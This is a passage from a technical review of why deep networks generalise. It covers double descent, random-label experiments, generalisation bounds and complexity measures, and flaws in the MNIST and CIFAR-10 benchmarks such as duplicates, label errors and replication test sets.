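A later master's thesis, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (Gu, 2024), reports a peak on CIFAR-10 without added label noise and suggests that the dataset's own labelling errors cause it. Nakkiran's team saw no such peak on the same dataset with a similar family of convolutional networks. They trained for 500,000 steps, or about 1,280 epochs, and Gu trained for 200 epochs, so training time may explain part of the difference. The two also define noise differently. Gu's random label can happen to be the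 right one, so "20% noise" means about 18% wrong labels, while in Nakkiran's experiments it means 20%.

### When more data does not help

Because the threshold depends on n, a network of fixed size can cross it as the training set grows. Nakkiran et al. define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Longer training raises this number, and label noise and data augmentation lower it. They expect unusual behaviour when the effective model complexity is close to n.

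Belkin's network with 50 hidden units shows how extra training data can fail to reduce test error. With 1,000 digits, it has four weights per target and is well past the interpolation threshold. With 4,000 digits, it is at the threshold, where errors are unusually high. The extra data lowers the error, but moving towards the peak raises it, and the two effects can cancel.

In CIFAR-10 experiments with noisy labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found that doubling the training set brought no improvement for some widths of a convolutional network, and for some widths even quadrupling it brought none. In language translation, some transformers did worse after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000. On Fashion-MNIST, the error of a random-features model peaked where the number of images equalled the number of features, so the error of a model with 1,000 features peaks when it is trained on 1,000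 images.

Double descent can also occur over training time. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet-18 fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the training set did better when training was stopped early.

Early stopping usually removes the peak, because training ends before the network has fitted the noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this may be why studies of how large language models improve with size generally don't show double descent. It also warns that the number of weights may be a poor measure of a neural network's complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that linear models show double descent too. A theory that predicts only that a peak exists therefore explains little about neural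 networks in particular. Predicting where the peak moves when n, the noise or the training time changes is a much harder test.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The figures below are for training without weight decay or augmentation. Inception, used here in a small version, is a convolutional network with parallel filters of different sizes, and AlexNet is an older convolutional design.

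| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The result defeats any explanation based on network size alone, for the following reasons:

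1. Such an explanation holds that a network of a given size can produce only a limited range of labellings. If it fits 50,000 labels, it has probably found a real pattern, so its test accuracy should be close to its training accuracy.
2. Random labels contain no pattern, so test accuracy must be about 10%.
3. If the network's range were limited enough, it would also fail to fit the random labels, and training accuracy would be low. Instead, Inception fitted all of them.
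4. The two runs used the same network, images and training settings, so any number calculated from these alone is the same for both. That number has to allow for Inception's gap of 90 percentage points with random labels, so it can't explain why the gap is only 14 with true ones.

Several standard measures of complexity fail in this way. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way, and it doesn't depend on the labels. Rademacher complexity measures directly how well a type of model can fit random labels:

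R = E[ max over h of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here each σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1, h(xᵢ) is the label that model h gives to image xᵢ, and E averages over the random labels. If, for every choice of random labels, some h matches them all, then R is 1, its maximum, and the resulting bound gives no guarantee. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one training example changes, also does not depend on the labels.

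Zhang's team considered whether regularisation, meaning deliberate limits such as weight decay, could explain why networks generalise. Removing weight decay and augmentation lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.1% to 85.8%, while switching to the three-layer fully connected network lowered it by another 33 points. They concluded that regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. It does restrict some networks, since AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.

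The experiment shows that the network can memorise the training set, but not that it memorises true labels in the same way. It also leaves open why such a network finds a solution that works on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, because the learning method generalises well without having a simple model class. An explanation has to take account of the labels, and probably of the training method too. Zhang and colleagues point to linear models, where SGD finds the solution with small weights, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

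Fitting random labels is a much weaker test on small subsets. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,073 weights for each class, so it can fit any labels on 1,000 images. Showing that a deep network can do the same adds almost no information. At this size, it is more useful to test whether a proposed explanation of generalisation predicts different results for true and random labels.

### Generalisation bounds

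A generalisation bound is a guarantee, calculated from the training set, that the test error is probably no higher than some value. The simplest kind assumes that training picks one of M possible networks:

test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The ln M term appears because training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the guarantee must cover all M networks at once. Theorists call this approach uniform convergence.

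A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing, such as a test error of at most 100%. The MNIST network with 1,000 hidden units has 795,010 weights, each stored in 32 bits, so there are M = 2^(32 × 795,010) possible networks and ln M is about 17.6 million. With 60,000 training digits, the square root comes to about 12, so the bound allows a test error up to 1,200 percentage points above the training error, and with 1,000 digits it allows about 9,400 points. Even for the linear classifier, which has 7,850 weights, the bound allows about 120 points with all 60,000 digits.

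### Bounds that grow with the training set

Since 2017, theorists have tried to replace the number of weights with quantities that reflect what training actually found. Some bounds depend on each layer's spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch its input, and on how far the weights have moved from their starting values. They have roughly this form:

bound ∝ (product of spectral norms) × (distance from the starting weights) / (margin × √n)

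The margin is the lead of the correct score over the highest wrong one.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two spectral-norm generalisation bounds on MNIST with a five-layer fully connected network of 1,024 units per layer. They trained with a batch size of one until 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training digits, n, increased, test error fell as n^(−0.43). The bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the product of spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to n and more than cancelled the √n in the denominator. If both trends held from 1,000 to 60,000 digits, the error would fall by a factor of 5.8 while the bounds rose by a factor of 16.

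Large constants are therefore not the only problem with these bounds, because they also move the wrong way as the training set grows. The researchers list five things that a satisfactory bound should do:

- be small enough to mean something
- change with width and depth as the error does
- apply to the network that SGD produces, without changes
- rise when more of the training labels are wrong
- fall with n at the same rate as the error

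No bound they knew of met all five.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence fails in some simple settings, even when the bound covers only the low-error networks that gradient descent would pick. Such networks can have decision boundaries that are mostly simple but contain tiny irregularities. These hardly affect test error, but a uniform bound has to account for them, which makes it nearly vacuous. The proofs cover specific constructed examples, not MNIST. The MNIST bounds behaved better with larger batches, and Nagarajan and Kolter don't rule out success for networks trained with weight decay.

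### The first useful bounds on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, produced the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training images. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a random network drawn from a distribution instead of a single network. P is a distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data, and Q is one chosen after training. With high probability,

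KL(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

The left side measures the gap between the two error rates of networks drawn from Q. For error rates a and b, it is a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The KL(Q ‖ P) term on the right measures how far training has moved the distribution of weights. The bound is small if Q stays close to P and its networks still fit the data. This can happen when the trained network sits in a wide region of good solutions.

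The researchers trained networks with SGD on 55,000 digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. They then gave each weight its own random spread and adjusted the weights and spreads to minimise the bound.

| Hidden layers | Labels | Weights | Test error, SGD network | Test error, random network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 | True | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| One of 1,200 | True | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
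| Two of 1,200 | True | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 | Random | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | Vacuous |

For the smallest network, KL(Q ‖ P) was 5,144. Adding the smaller terms and dividing by the 55,000 images gives about 0.094. With the random network's training error of 2.8%, the left side of the bound equals 0.094 when the test error is 16.1%.

The bound is about five times the measured error, but it separates true labels from random ones, which no measure based on size alone can do. It still does not meet some of Nagarajan and Kolter's requirements, because it applies to the randomised network rather than the one SGD found, and it rises with width while the SGD network's error stays level or falls.

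It would be hard to get a useful bound from the same method on small subsets. With 1,000 digits and the same training error, KL(Q ‖ P) would have to be below roughly 550, about a tenth of the value above, for the bound to fall below the 50% error of guessing between two classes. Optimising the bound on fewer images would probably produce a smaller KL(Q ‖ P), but these experiments don't show how much smaller.

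### Ranking thousands of networks

Even a loose bound could be useful if it ranked networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. They varied seven settings, including width, depth, learning rate and batch size, and compared 40 complexity measures with the generalisation gap.

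They scored each measure with Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average over all pairs. A high τ can mislead. In their experiments, a measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would get τ = 0.36, because depth strongly affects the gap. When they computed τ separately for each setting and averaged the results, the same measure got only 0.11.

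Measures of sharpness, which reflect how quickly the loss rises as the weights move, did best overall. A bound based on spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so networks with a larger bound tended to generalise better.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging results across settings. A measure that is always right in nine settings and always wrong in a tenth scores 90% on average, but a theory that fails completely in one setting is wrong about something important. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, also varying the training-set size, and judged each measure by its worst setting. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation error.

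Most of the measures reliably predicted that the gap shrinks with more training data, though the effects of changing width and depth were hard for all of them to predict. For changes in n, this is a more favourable result than Nagarajan and Kolter's, but the experiments used different networks and training settings, and getting the direction right is a much easier test than matching the rate. A measure that falls as n^(−0.1) passes the direction test even if the error falls as n^(−0.5).

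### Recent bounds and measures

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether complexity measures stay stable under changes to training that barely affect test error. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and calculated its path norm, which adds up the strengths of all the routes through the network. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as n grew. With Adam, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell consistently. Cutting Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000. The test error was about the same in all three cases.

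A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to these choices, but its values were nearly identical for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose actual learning curves differ greatly in height and slope. Several measures of this type also barely changed when training labels were wrong. According to Zhang and Louis, even the tightest recent bounds, which are based on compressing the trained network, fail their checks.

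The measure that did best relies on the same quantity as Guess and Check. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. In the PAC-Bayes formula, take P to be the random networks and Q to be those among them that fit. The training error is then zero and KL(Q ‖ P) is ln(1/p), so the formula becomes

−ln(1 − test error) ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

If the labels are random and there are ten classes, p is about 10^(−n), and for large n the bound is about 90%, the error rate of random guessing. True labels that suit the network have a much higher p, which makes the bound on the error smaller.

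This bound was close to the measured error, ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the different slopes of their learning curves. It also rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels in a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST with 10,000 images. They estimated p with a Gaussian process because random sampling was not feasible.

The bound is stable, but it doesn't account for the optimiser or for features the network learns during training. Strictly, it applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, and Pakman and colleagues found on MNIST that such a network can be much less accurate than a trained one. A measure that is the same for both can't explain this difference. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead seeks non-vacuous bounds for unmodified trained networks.

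### A practical test for a theory

Almost any theory with an adjustable constant can match the error at one setting, such as 1,000 clean MNIST digits. A much harder test is to fix the constants there and then predict the results of other experiments without further adjustment.

- **Sample size:** the theory should predict the slope of the learning curve, which is much steeper for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.
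- **Label noise:** the prediction should rise as more training labels become random, reaching 90% error when all of them are. If the theory covers double descent, it should also predict how far the peak moves.
- **Dataset:** the same formula should work for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no new constant for each.
- **Training choices:** changing the optimiser or learning rate should change the prediction only if it changes the test error.

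Small subsets make it practical to test predictions under many conditions. Five sample sizes, four noise levels, three datasets and ten random subsets of each size come to 600 runs per network, most of them short. The researcher should report the worst prediction as well as the average. The sample sizes should also cover a wide range, say from 250 to 4,000 images. Over that range, an error that falls as n^(−0.4) drops to a third of its starting value, while one that falls as n^(−0.1) drops only to three-quarters. If two datasets differ in this way, a theory that predicts the same slope for both will fail the test even if its prediction at 1,000 images is right.

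## Faults in the images and how narrow the datasets are

A peculiarity of the images can make a theory predict test error correctly at several sample sizes and noise levels. Some CIFAR-10 test images are near-copies of training images, a few labels in both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets are wrong, and researchers have tuned models against the same test images for decades. These faults are mostly small, and some almost disappear on a 1,000-image subset. The narrowness of the two datasets is a bigger problem, and using a smaller training set doesn't reduce it.

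### Near-duplicates

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for CIFAR-10 test images that have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. They trained a small convolutional network, used its features to find each test image's nearest training image, and inspected the pairs by eye. They counted two images as duplicates if they showed the same photograph with, for example, shifted colours or a different crop, or if they showed two photographs so alike that the difference is noticeable only at second glance. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with one elsewhere in the test set. The usually quoted figure of 3.3% (3.25% before rounding) includes both groups, and the 286 alone make up 2.9% of the test set.

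The number of CIFAR-10 test images with near-duplicates in the training set depends on how near-duplicates are defined. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, counted about 800, or 8% of the test set, by including any pair that shows the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, stretch, colour or position differs.

Networks that have memorised the training set can easily classify test images that have duplicates in it. In Barz and Denzler's tests, a 110-layer ResNet misclassified none of these images, compared with 5.3% of the whole test set. They then replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images to make ciFAIR-10. The error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on average, and the only two networks that swapped ranks had differed by 0.01 points on the original test set.

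Memorisation probably explains less than half of the rise in the ResNet's error from 5.26% to 5.77%. The rise amounts to 51 extra mistakes on about 325 new images, so the ResNet got about 16% of the new images wrong. Deleting the 286 duplicates without replacing them would have raised its error only to 5.41%. The new images must therefore be harder than the average CIFAR-10 test image.

A random 1,000-image subset of CIFAR-10 holds 2% of the training images. If each of the 286 affected test images has one duplicate in the full training set, only about 6 of the 10,000 test images will have a duplicate in the subset. The number rises to about 7 if 3.3% of test images are affected, and to 16 if 800 are. A model with 40% accuracy would normally get two or three of the six right. Getting all six right would raise its accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points, while the standard error from the test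 images is 0.49 points. Using such a small training subset therefore almost removes the effect of duplicates.

MNIST has almost no duplicate images. Yadav and Bottou found three duplicate digits in the NIST collection. Only one was in the part used for MNIST, and MNIST's creators had removed it.

### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets for label errors. They took class probabilities for each test image from a network that had not trained on it. A program flagged images whose given label looked unlikely compared with the best alternative, allowing for classes the network tends to confuse. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image, and the team counted the label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

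The table compares the errors with gaps between models from experiments described earlier, and from Barz and Denzler's tests.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images flagged | 100 | 275 |
| Labels that the workers rejected | 15 (0.15%) | 54 (0.54%) |
| Rejected labels with an agreed replacement | 10 | 18 |
| Example gap between models, full training set | 34 images (infinitely wide convolutional and fully connected networks) | 33 images (ResNeXt and Wide ResNet) |
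| Example gap between models, small subset | 550 images (convolutional and fully connected, n = 1,000) | 280 images (Harmonic Networks and tuned baseline, n = 500) |

When two good models are trained on the full training set, the gap between their error counts is similar to the number of wrong test labels. The most accurate models make fewer errors than there are rejected labels. The MNIST ensemble with 9 errors must have reproduced at least 6 of the 15 rejected labels, and the vision transformer with 50 errors on CIFAR-10 at least 4 of the 54. Differences in accuracy between such models partly reflect how well each one predicts the labellers' mistakes.

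Wrong test labels matter less when the training set is small, because the differences between models' error counts are then much larger than the number of wrong labels. A wrong label affects a comparison between two models only if they disagree about that image, so only some of the wrong labels distort the result.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the ranking of 13 CIFAR-10 models unchanged. They also warn that VGG-11, a convolutional network with 11 layers, would overtake the 19-layer VGG-19 if the share of mislabelled test images rose by 5 percentage points. They base this on the two networks' results on only 18 images, those with an agreed replacement label. The share of such images would also have to rise nearly thirtyfold, from 0.18% to about 5%.

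The true error rates are probably higher than estimated, because the crd workers saw only flagged images. When experts reviewed unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have far fewer classes to confuse, so their true rates probably exceed the estimates by less. The study did not check training labels. If they are wrong as often as test labels, a 1,000-image CIFAR-10 subset contains about five wrong labels. The double-descent experiments added 100 to 200 wrong labels per 1,000 images.

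### A new test set for CIFAR-10

If researchers publish only the ideas that raise the score on CIFAR-10's public test set, their methods may end up fitting those particular 10,000 images. To measure this, Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1, a test set of about 2,000 images that had not been used to train or test earlier models. They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search term in Tiny Images, then collected new images under the same terms in the same proportions. One researcher selected images as the paid students had for CIFAR-10, and another checked them.

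All 30 models in the first study did worse on the new images. Most deep networks lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy, and some older methods lost up to 15. A second study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), added newer models and found losses of 3 to 15 points. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies in the second study.

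| Model | Original test set | New test set | Points lost | Error multiplies by | Drop in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| AlexNet-style network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
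| PyramidNet with automatically chosen distortions | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |

The first study tested several explanations for the drop in accuracy on the new images. Chance could account for about 1.2 points and near-duplicates for at most 1 point. Retuning a VGG network recovered 0.6 points. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half by less than 0.5 points. When the researchers reshuffled the original training and test images and trained again, accuracy stayed close to the original scores.

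The team does not attribute the drop in accuracy to reuse of the test set. If tuning had fitted models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they come from the most rounds of tuning. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the best models lost the fewest percentage points. However, error ratios suggest the opposite, because the best model's error nearly tripled while the weakest model's error less than doubled.

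A simple model in the 2019 paper reconciles the two. Suppose each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and difficulties follow a bell curve. A model's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ(z), with z = (skill − average difficulty) / √(spread² + 1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and have the same spread of difficulty, z drops by the same amount for every model. The last column shows drops of 0.44 to 0.47 across very different models, so a uniform increase in difficulty fits the results well. The ResNet's 14.8% error on the new test set is also close to its 16% on Barz and Denzler's replacement images. Two teams adding pictures from Tiny Images ended up with images about equally hard.

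The direct evidence that selection makes images harder comes from ImageNet. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. The sets differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the set with the least-picked images and 2.1 points above it in the set with the most-picked. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later attributed much of the drop to a statistical bias in how the ImageNet replication matched these picking rates. That analysis does not cover CIFAR-10.

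Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test set could still have lowered every model's accuracy by a similar number of points, which their method would not detect. A second replication, CIFAR-10.2, used different annotators. According to *Deephys* (2023), a paper on diagnosing networks, accuracy is about 10 points lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, and the replication has many more mislabelled and difficult images.

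A smaller training set probably makes the drop in percentage points larger. If z fell by 0.45 for a model with 40% accuracy, its accuracy on the new images would be about 24%. This is an extrapolation, since every model in the two studies scored at least 82% on the original test set. The ranking of models should change less than their scores.

No one can now build another such test set from the official source, because Tiny Images was withdrawn in 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its labels included racist and sexist slurs. CIFAR-10, the replacement images in ciFAIR-10 and the new test sets remain available.

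### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allows a cleaner test of the effects of reusing a test set, because its makers left out 50,000 test digits that came from the same source as the 10,000 they used. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the missing digits from the original NIST scans and called the result QMNIST. They trained models on the usual 60,000 digits and tested them on both sets of test digits.

| Model | Error, official 10,000 | Error, restored 50,000 |
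|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| One layer of 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All the models did slightly worse on the restored digits, and their ranking barely changed. Twenty-five years of reuse have therefore inflated accuracy on the official test set by at most a few tenths of a percentage point. Some of the drop may instead be because the census half of that set is unusually clean.

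Yadav and Bottou explain why reusing a test set affects model rankings less than scores. Suppose model A misclassifies 200 of 10,000 digits and model B misclassifies 170, with 40 of the errors made only by A and 10 only by B. After allowing for 50 experiments on the same test set, the 95% confidence interval for A's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, which includes B's 1.7%. But a paired comparison, which ignores the digits that both models get wrong, still favours B with 95% confidence after as many as 4,545 comparisons.

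With 1,000 training digits and about 10% error, a bias of a few tenths of a percentage point is well below the variation between subsets. QMNIST is still useful at that size because testing on all of its 60,000 test digits cuts the standard error at 90% accuracy from 0.30 to 0.12 percentage points.

### Few directions of variation

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of a loop. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe how its images vary. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. Using k neighbours,

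dimension ≈ 1 / [ average of ln(T_k / T_j) for j = 1 to k − 1 ]

If an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances 8, 9 and 10, the natural logs of 10/8 and 10/9 average 0.164, and the inverse of that average gives an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 6. If they are at 9.5, 9.8 and 10, the estimate is 28. The second estimate is higher because, in many dimensions, most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance.

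| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

The ranges come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours. Spigler and colleagues' estimates were slightly higher, at 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues checked the method on images from a generator with only 10 inputs free to vary, and the estimates settled at around 10.

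"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. It used a generator with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs to make pictures of two dog breeds, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell the breeds apart. The network needed more images to reach the same error when the dimension was higher, while enlarging the pictures without adding variation made almost no difference. On real datasets, the number of images needed broadly followed the estimated dimension, but some learning curves crossed at small sample sizes. Dimension alone is therefore a poor guide to which dataset is harder at n = 1,000.

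### Why MNIST accepts so many theories

Many theories of generalisation assume some version of smoothness, meaning that images with similar pixel values usually have the same label. A theory based on small weights predicts that networks learn functions that change slowly between training images. Many kernel theories predict much the same, for a different reason.

Nearby images in MNIST nearly always share a label. Copying the majority label of the three nearest training digits gives 97% accuracy with no further learning. Any method that favours smooth functions will therefore generalise, and a theory that predicts this will look right even if its explanation is wrong. MNIST's low intrinsic dimension, d, also helps. With n training images, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many images. That is about 8,000 times as many for MNIST,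 where the top estimate of d is 13, and 67 million times as many for CIFAR-10, where it is 26.

Cutting the MNIST training set to 1,000 digits makes the test only a little harder, because test digits are still fairly close to their nearest training digits. A stronger test uses a task where small changes in the input often change the answer, such as the modular addition in the grokking experiments. A method that assumes similar inputs have similar answers will fail on such a task.

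CIFAR-10 is less smooth than MNIST but also narrow. Recht and colleagues found that 25 search terms per class account for over 95% of its images. For "airplane", the most common term was "stealth bomber" and the third most common was "stealth fighter". In MNIST, a rounding error left the average digit half a pixel off centre, and Yadav and Bottou found that networks trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the official test set.

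### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The official test images come from the same sources as the training images, so they can't show how well a model handles similar images from elsewhere. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, tested this by pairing MNIST with SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, and CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. The datasets in each pair share the same ten classes. Gabdullin removed the CIFAR-10 images from CINIC-10 before the tests.

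| Trained on | Tested on | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | LeNet | under 20% |
| SVHN | MNIST | LeNet | 55–58% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet images only | ResNet-20 | about 43% |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet images only | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | about 43% |

Training on the more varied digit images transferred better, as it did in NIST's experiment with census workers and students. A network trained on MNIST does little better than guessing on house numbers, which can have cluttered backgrounds and dark digits on light walls.

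The photograph results are harder to interpret because the study doesn't report how well each ResNet-20 did on new images from its own dataset. Training also ran for 1,000 epochs, but accuracy on the other dataset peaked near epoch 70, at 55% for the network trained on ImageNet pictures. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect overtraining as well as the change of dataset. The networks also trained on the full datasets, and one trained on 1,000 images would have seen even less variety and would probably transfer worse.

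### The same objects with different image statistics

Test images can also share superficial patterns with the training images, such as the amount of fine detail. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) changed these patterns while keeping the objects recognisable to people. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry its overall shapes to fine ones that carry edges and texture. Jo and Bengio made one version of each dataset by removing the finest waves, and another by removing the same randomly chosen 10% of waves from every image. The table gives the test errors of a 200-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

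| Trained on | Ordinary images | Finest waves removed | Random waves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Finest waves removed | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random waves removed | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors when the fine detail was missing, even though people could still recognise the objects. A 92-layer network did about the same, so extra depth hardly helped. The largest gap between test sets was about 8 points on SVHN, compared with 28 on CIFAR-10.

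Jo and Bengio conclude that convolutional networks tend to learn surface patterns instead of abstract concepts. Networks trained on the original images and both filtered versions did well on all three, which weakens this conclusion somewhat. Jo and Bengio doubt that this reflects real understanding, and suspect that another kind of alteration would lower accuracy again. Either way, high accuracy on the ordinary test set doesn't show which patterns a network relies on. Jo and Bengio left out MNIST because its mostly empty images became hard to read after filtering.

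The experiment used full training sets and a single seed. Researchers who want to repeat it on small subsets could use CIFAR-10-C, which, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths.

### What the substitutes repair

Each alternative dataset fixes some of these problems and leaves others.

| Dataset | What it repairs | What remains |
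|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 | Near-duplicates | Same narrow training images |
| QMNIST | Small, heavily reused test set | Easy, smooth task |
| Fashion-MNIST | Very low error rates | Ten classes of small grey images, with near-duplicates |
| EMNIST | Few classes | Small grey images of handwriting |
| CINIC-10 | Single source of photographs, no validation set | Low resolution, ten classes, less careful selection |
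| MNIST-1D | Small gaps between kinds of model | Short signals instead of images |
| Synthetic data with a known rule | Wrong labels, unknown difficulty | Uncertain relevance to real images |

Fashion-MNIST is the easiest replacement for MNIST because users need only change the download address (*Fashion-MNIST*, 2017). A simple linear classifier scores 82.9% on it and 91.3% on MNIST. But *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of its test images as near-duplicates, which lowered that classifier's accuracy by 0.9 points. If each of those 598 images has one duplicate in the full training set, only about 10 would still have one in a random subset of 1,000 training images.

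*In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) describes the letters version of EMNIST, which merges upper and lower case into 26 classes. A 1,000-image subset has only about 38 examples per class, so adding classes without adding images also makes each class harder to learn.

*CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) combined all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 from ImageNet and split them into equal training, validation and test sets of 90,000. File names record where each image came from, so researchers can train on one source and test on the other. The ImageNet pictures are noisier and less carefully centred, and the "deer" class includes some cows and goats. A ResNet-18 had 9.7% test error.

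MNIST-1D replaces images with short one-dimensional signals, 20 times smaller than MNIST images. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) reports accuracies on it of 32% for a linear model, 68% for a nonlinear one and 94% for a convolutional one. On MNIST the same kinds of model score 94%, over 99% and over 99%. Researchers testing theories of why convolution helps therefore have a 26-point gap between the nonlinear and convolutional models to explain on MNIST-1D, but almost none on full MNIST.

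With synthetic data, researchers write the labelling rule themselves, so there are no labelling mistakes, and they can generate unlimited new test examples. They can also change one property at a time, as Pope and colleagues did with dimension. The main risk is that the rule happens to suit the theory being tested. The generated photographs in CIFAR-5m, which Vyas and colleagues used, look more realistic but inherit the biases of the model that made them.

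### The case for small benchmarks

Small benchmarks take little compute to rerun, and everyone works with the same images. Greydanus questions how much research on how deep learning works needs large scale, and shows that a dataset small enough to use on a laptop can reproduce double descent.

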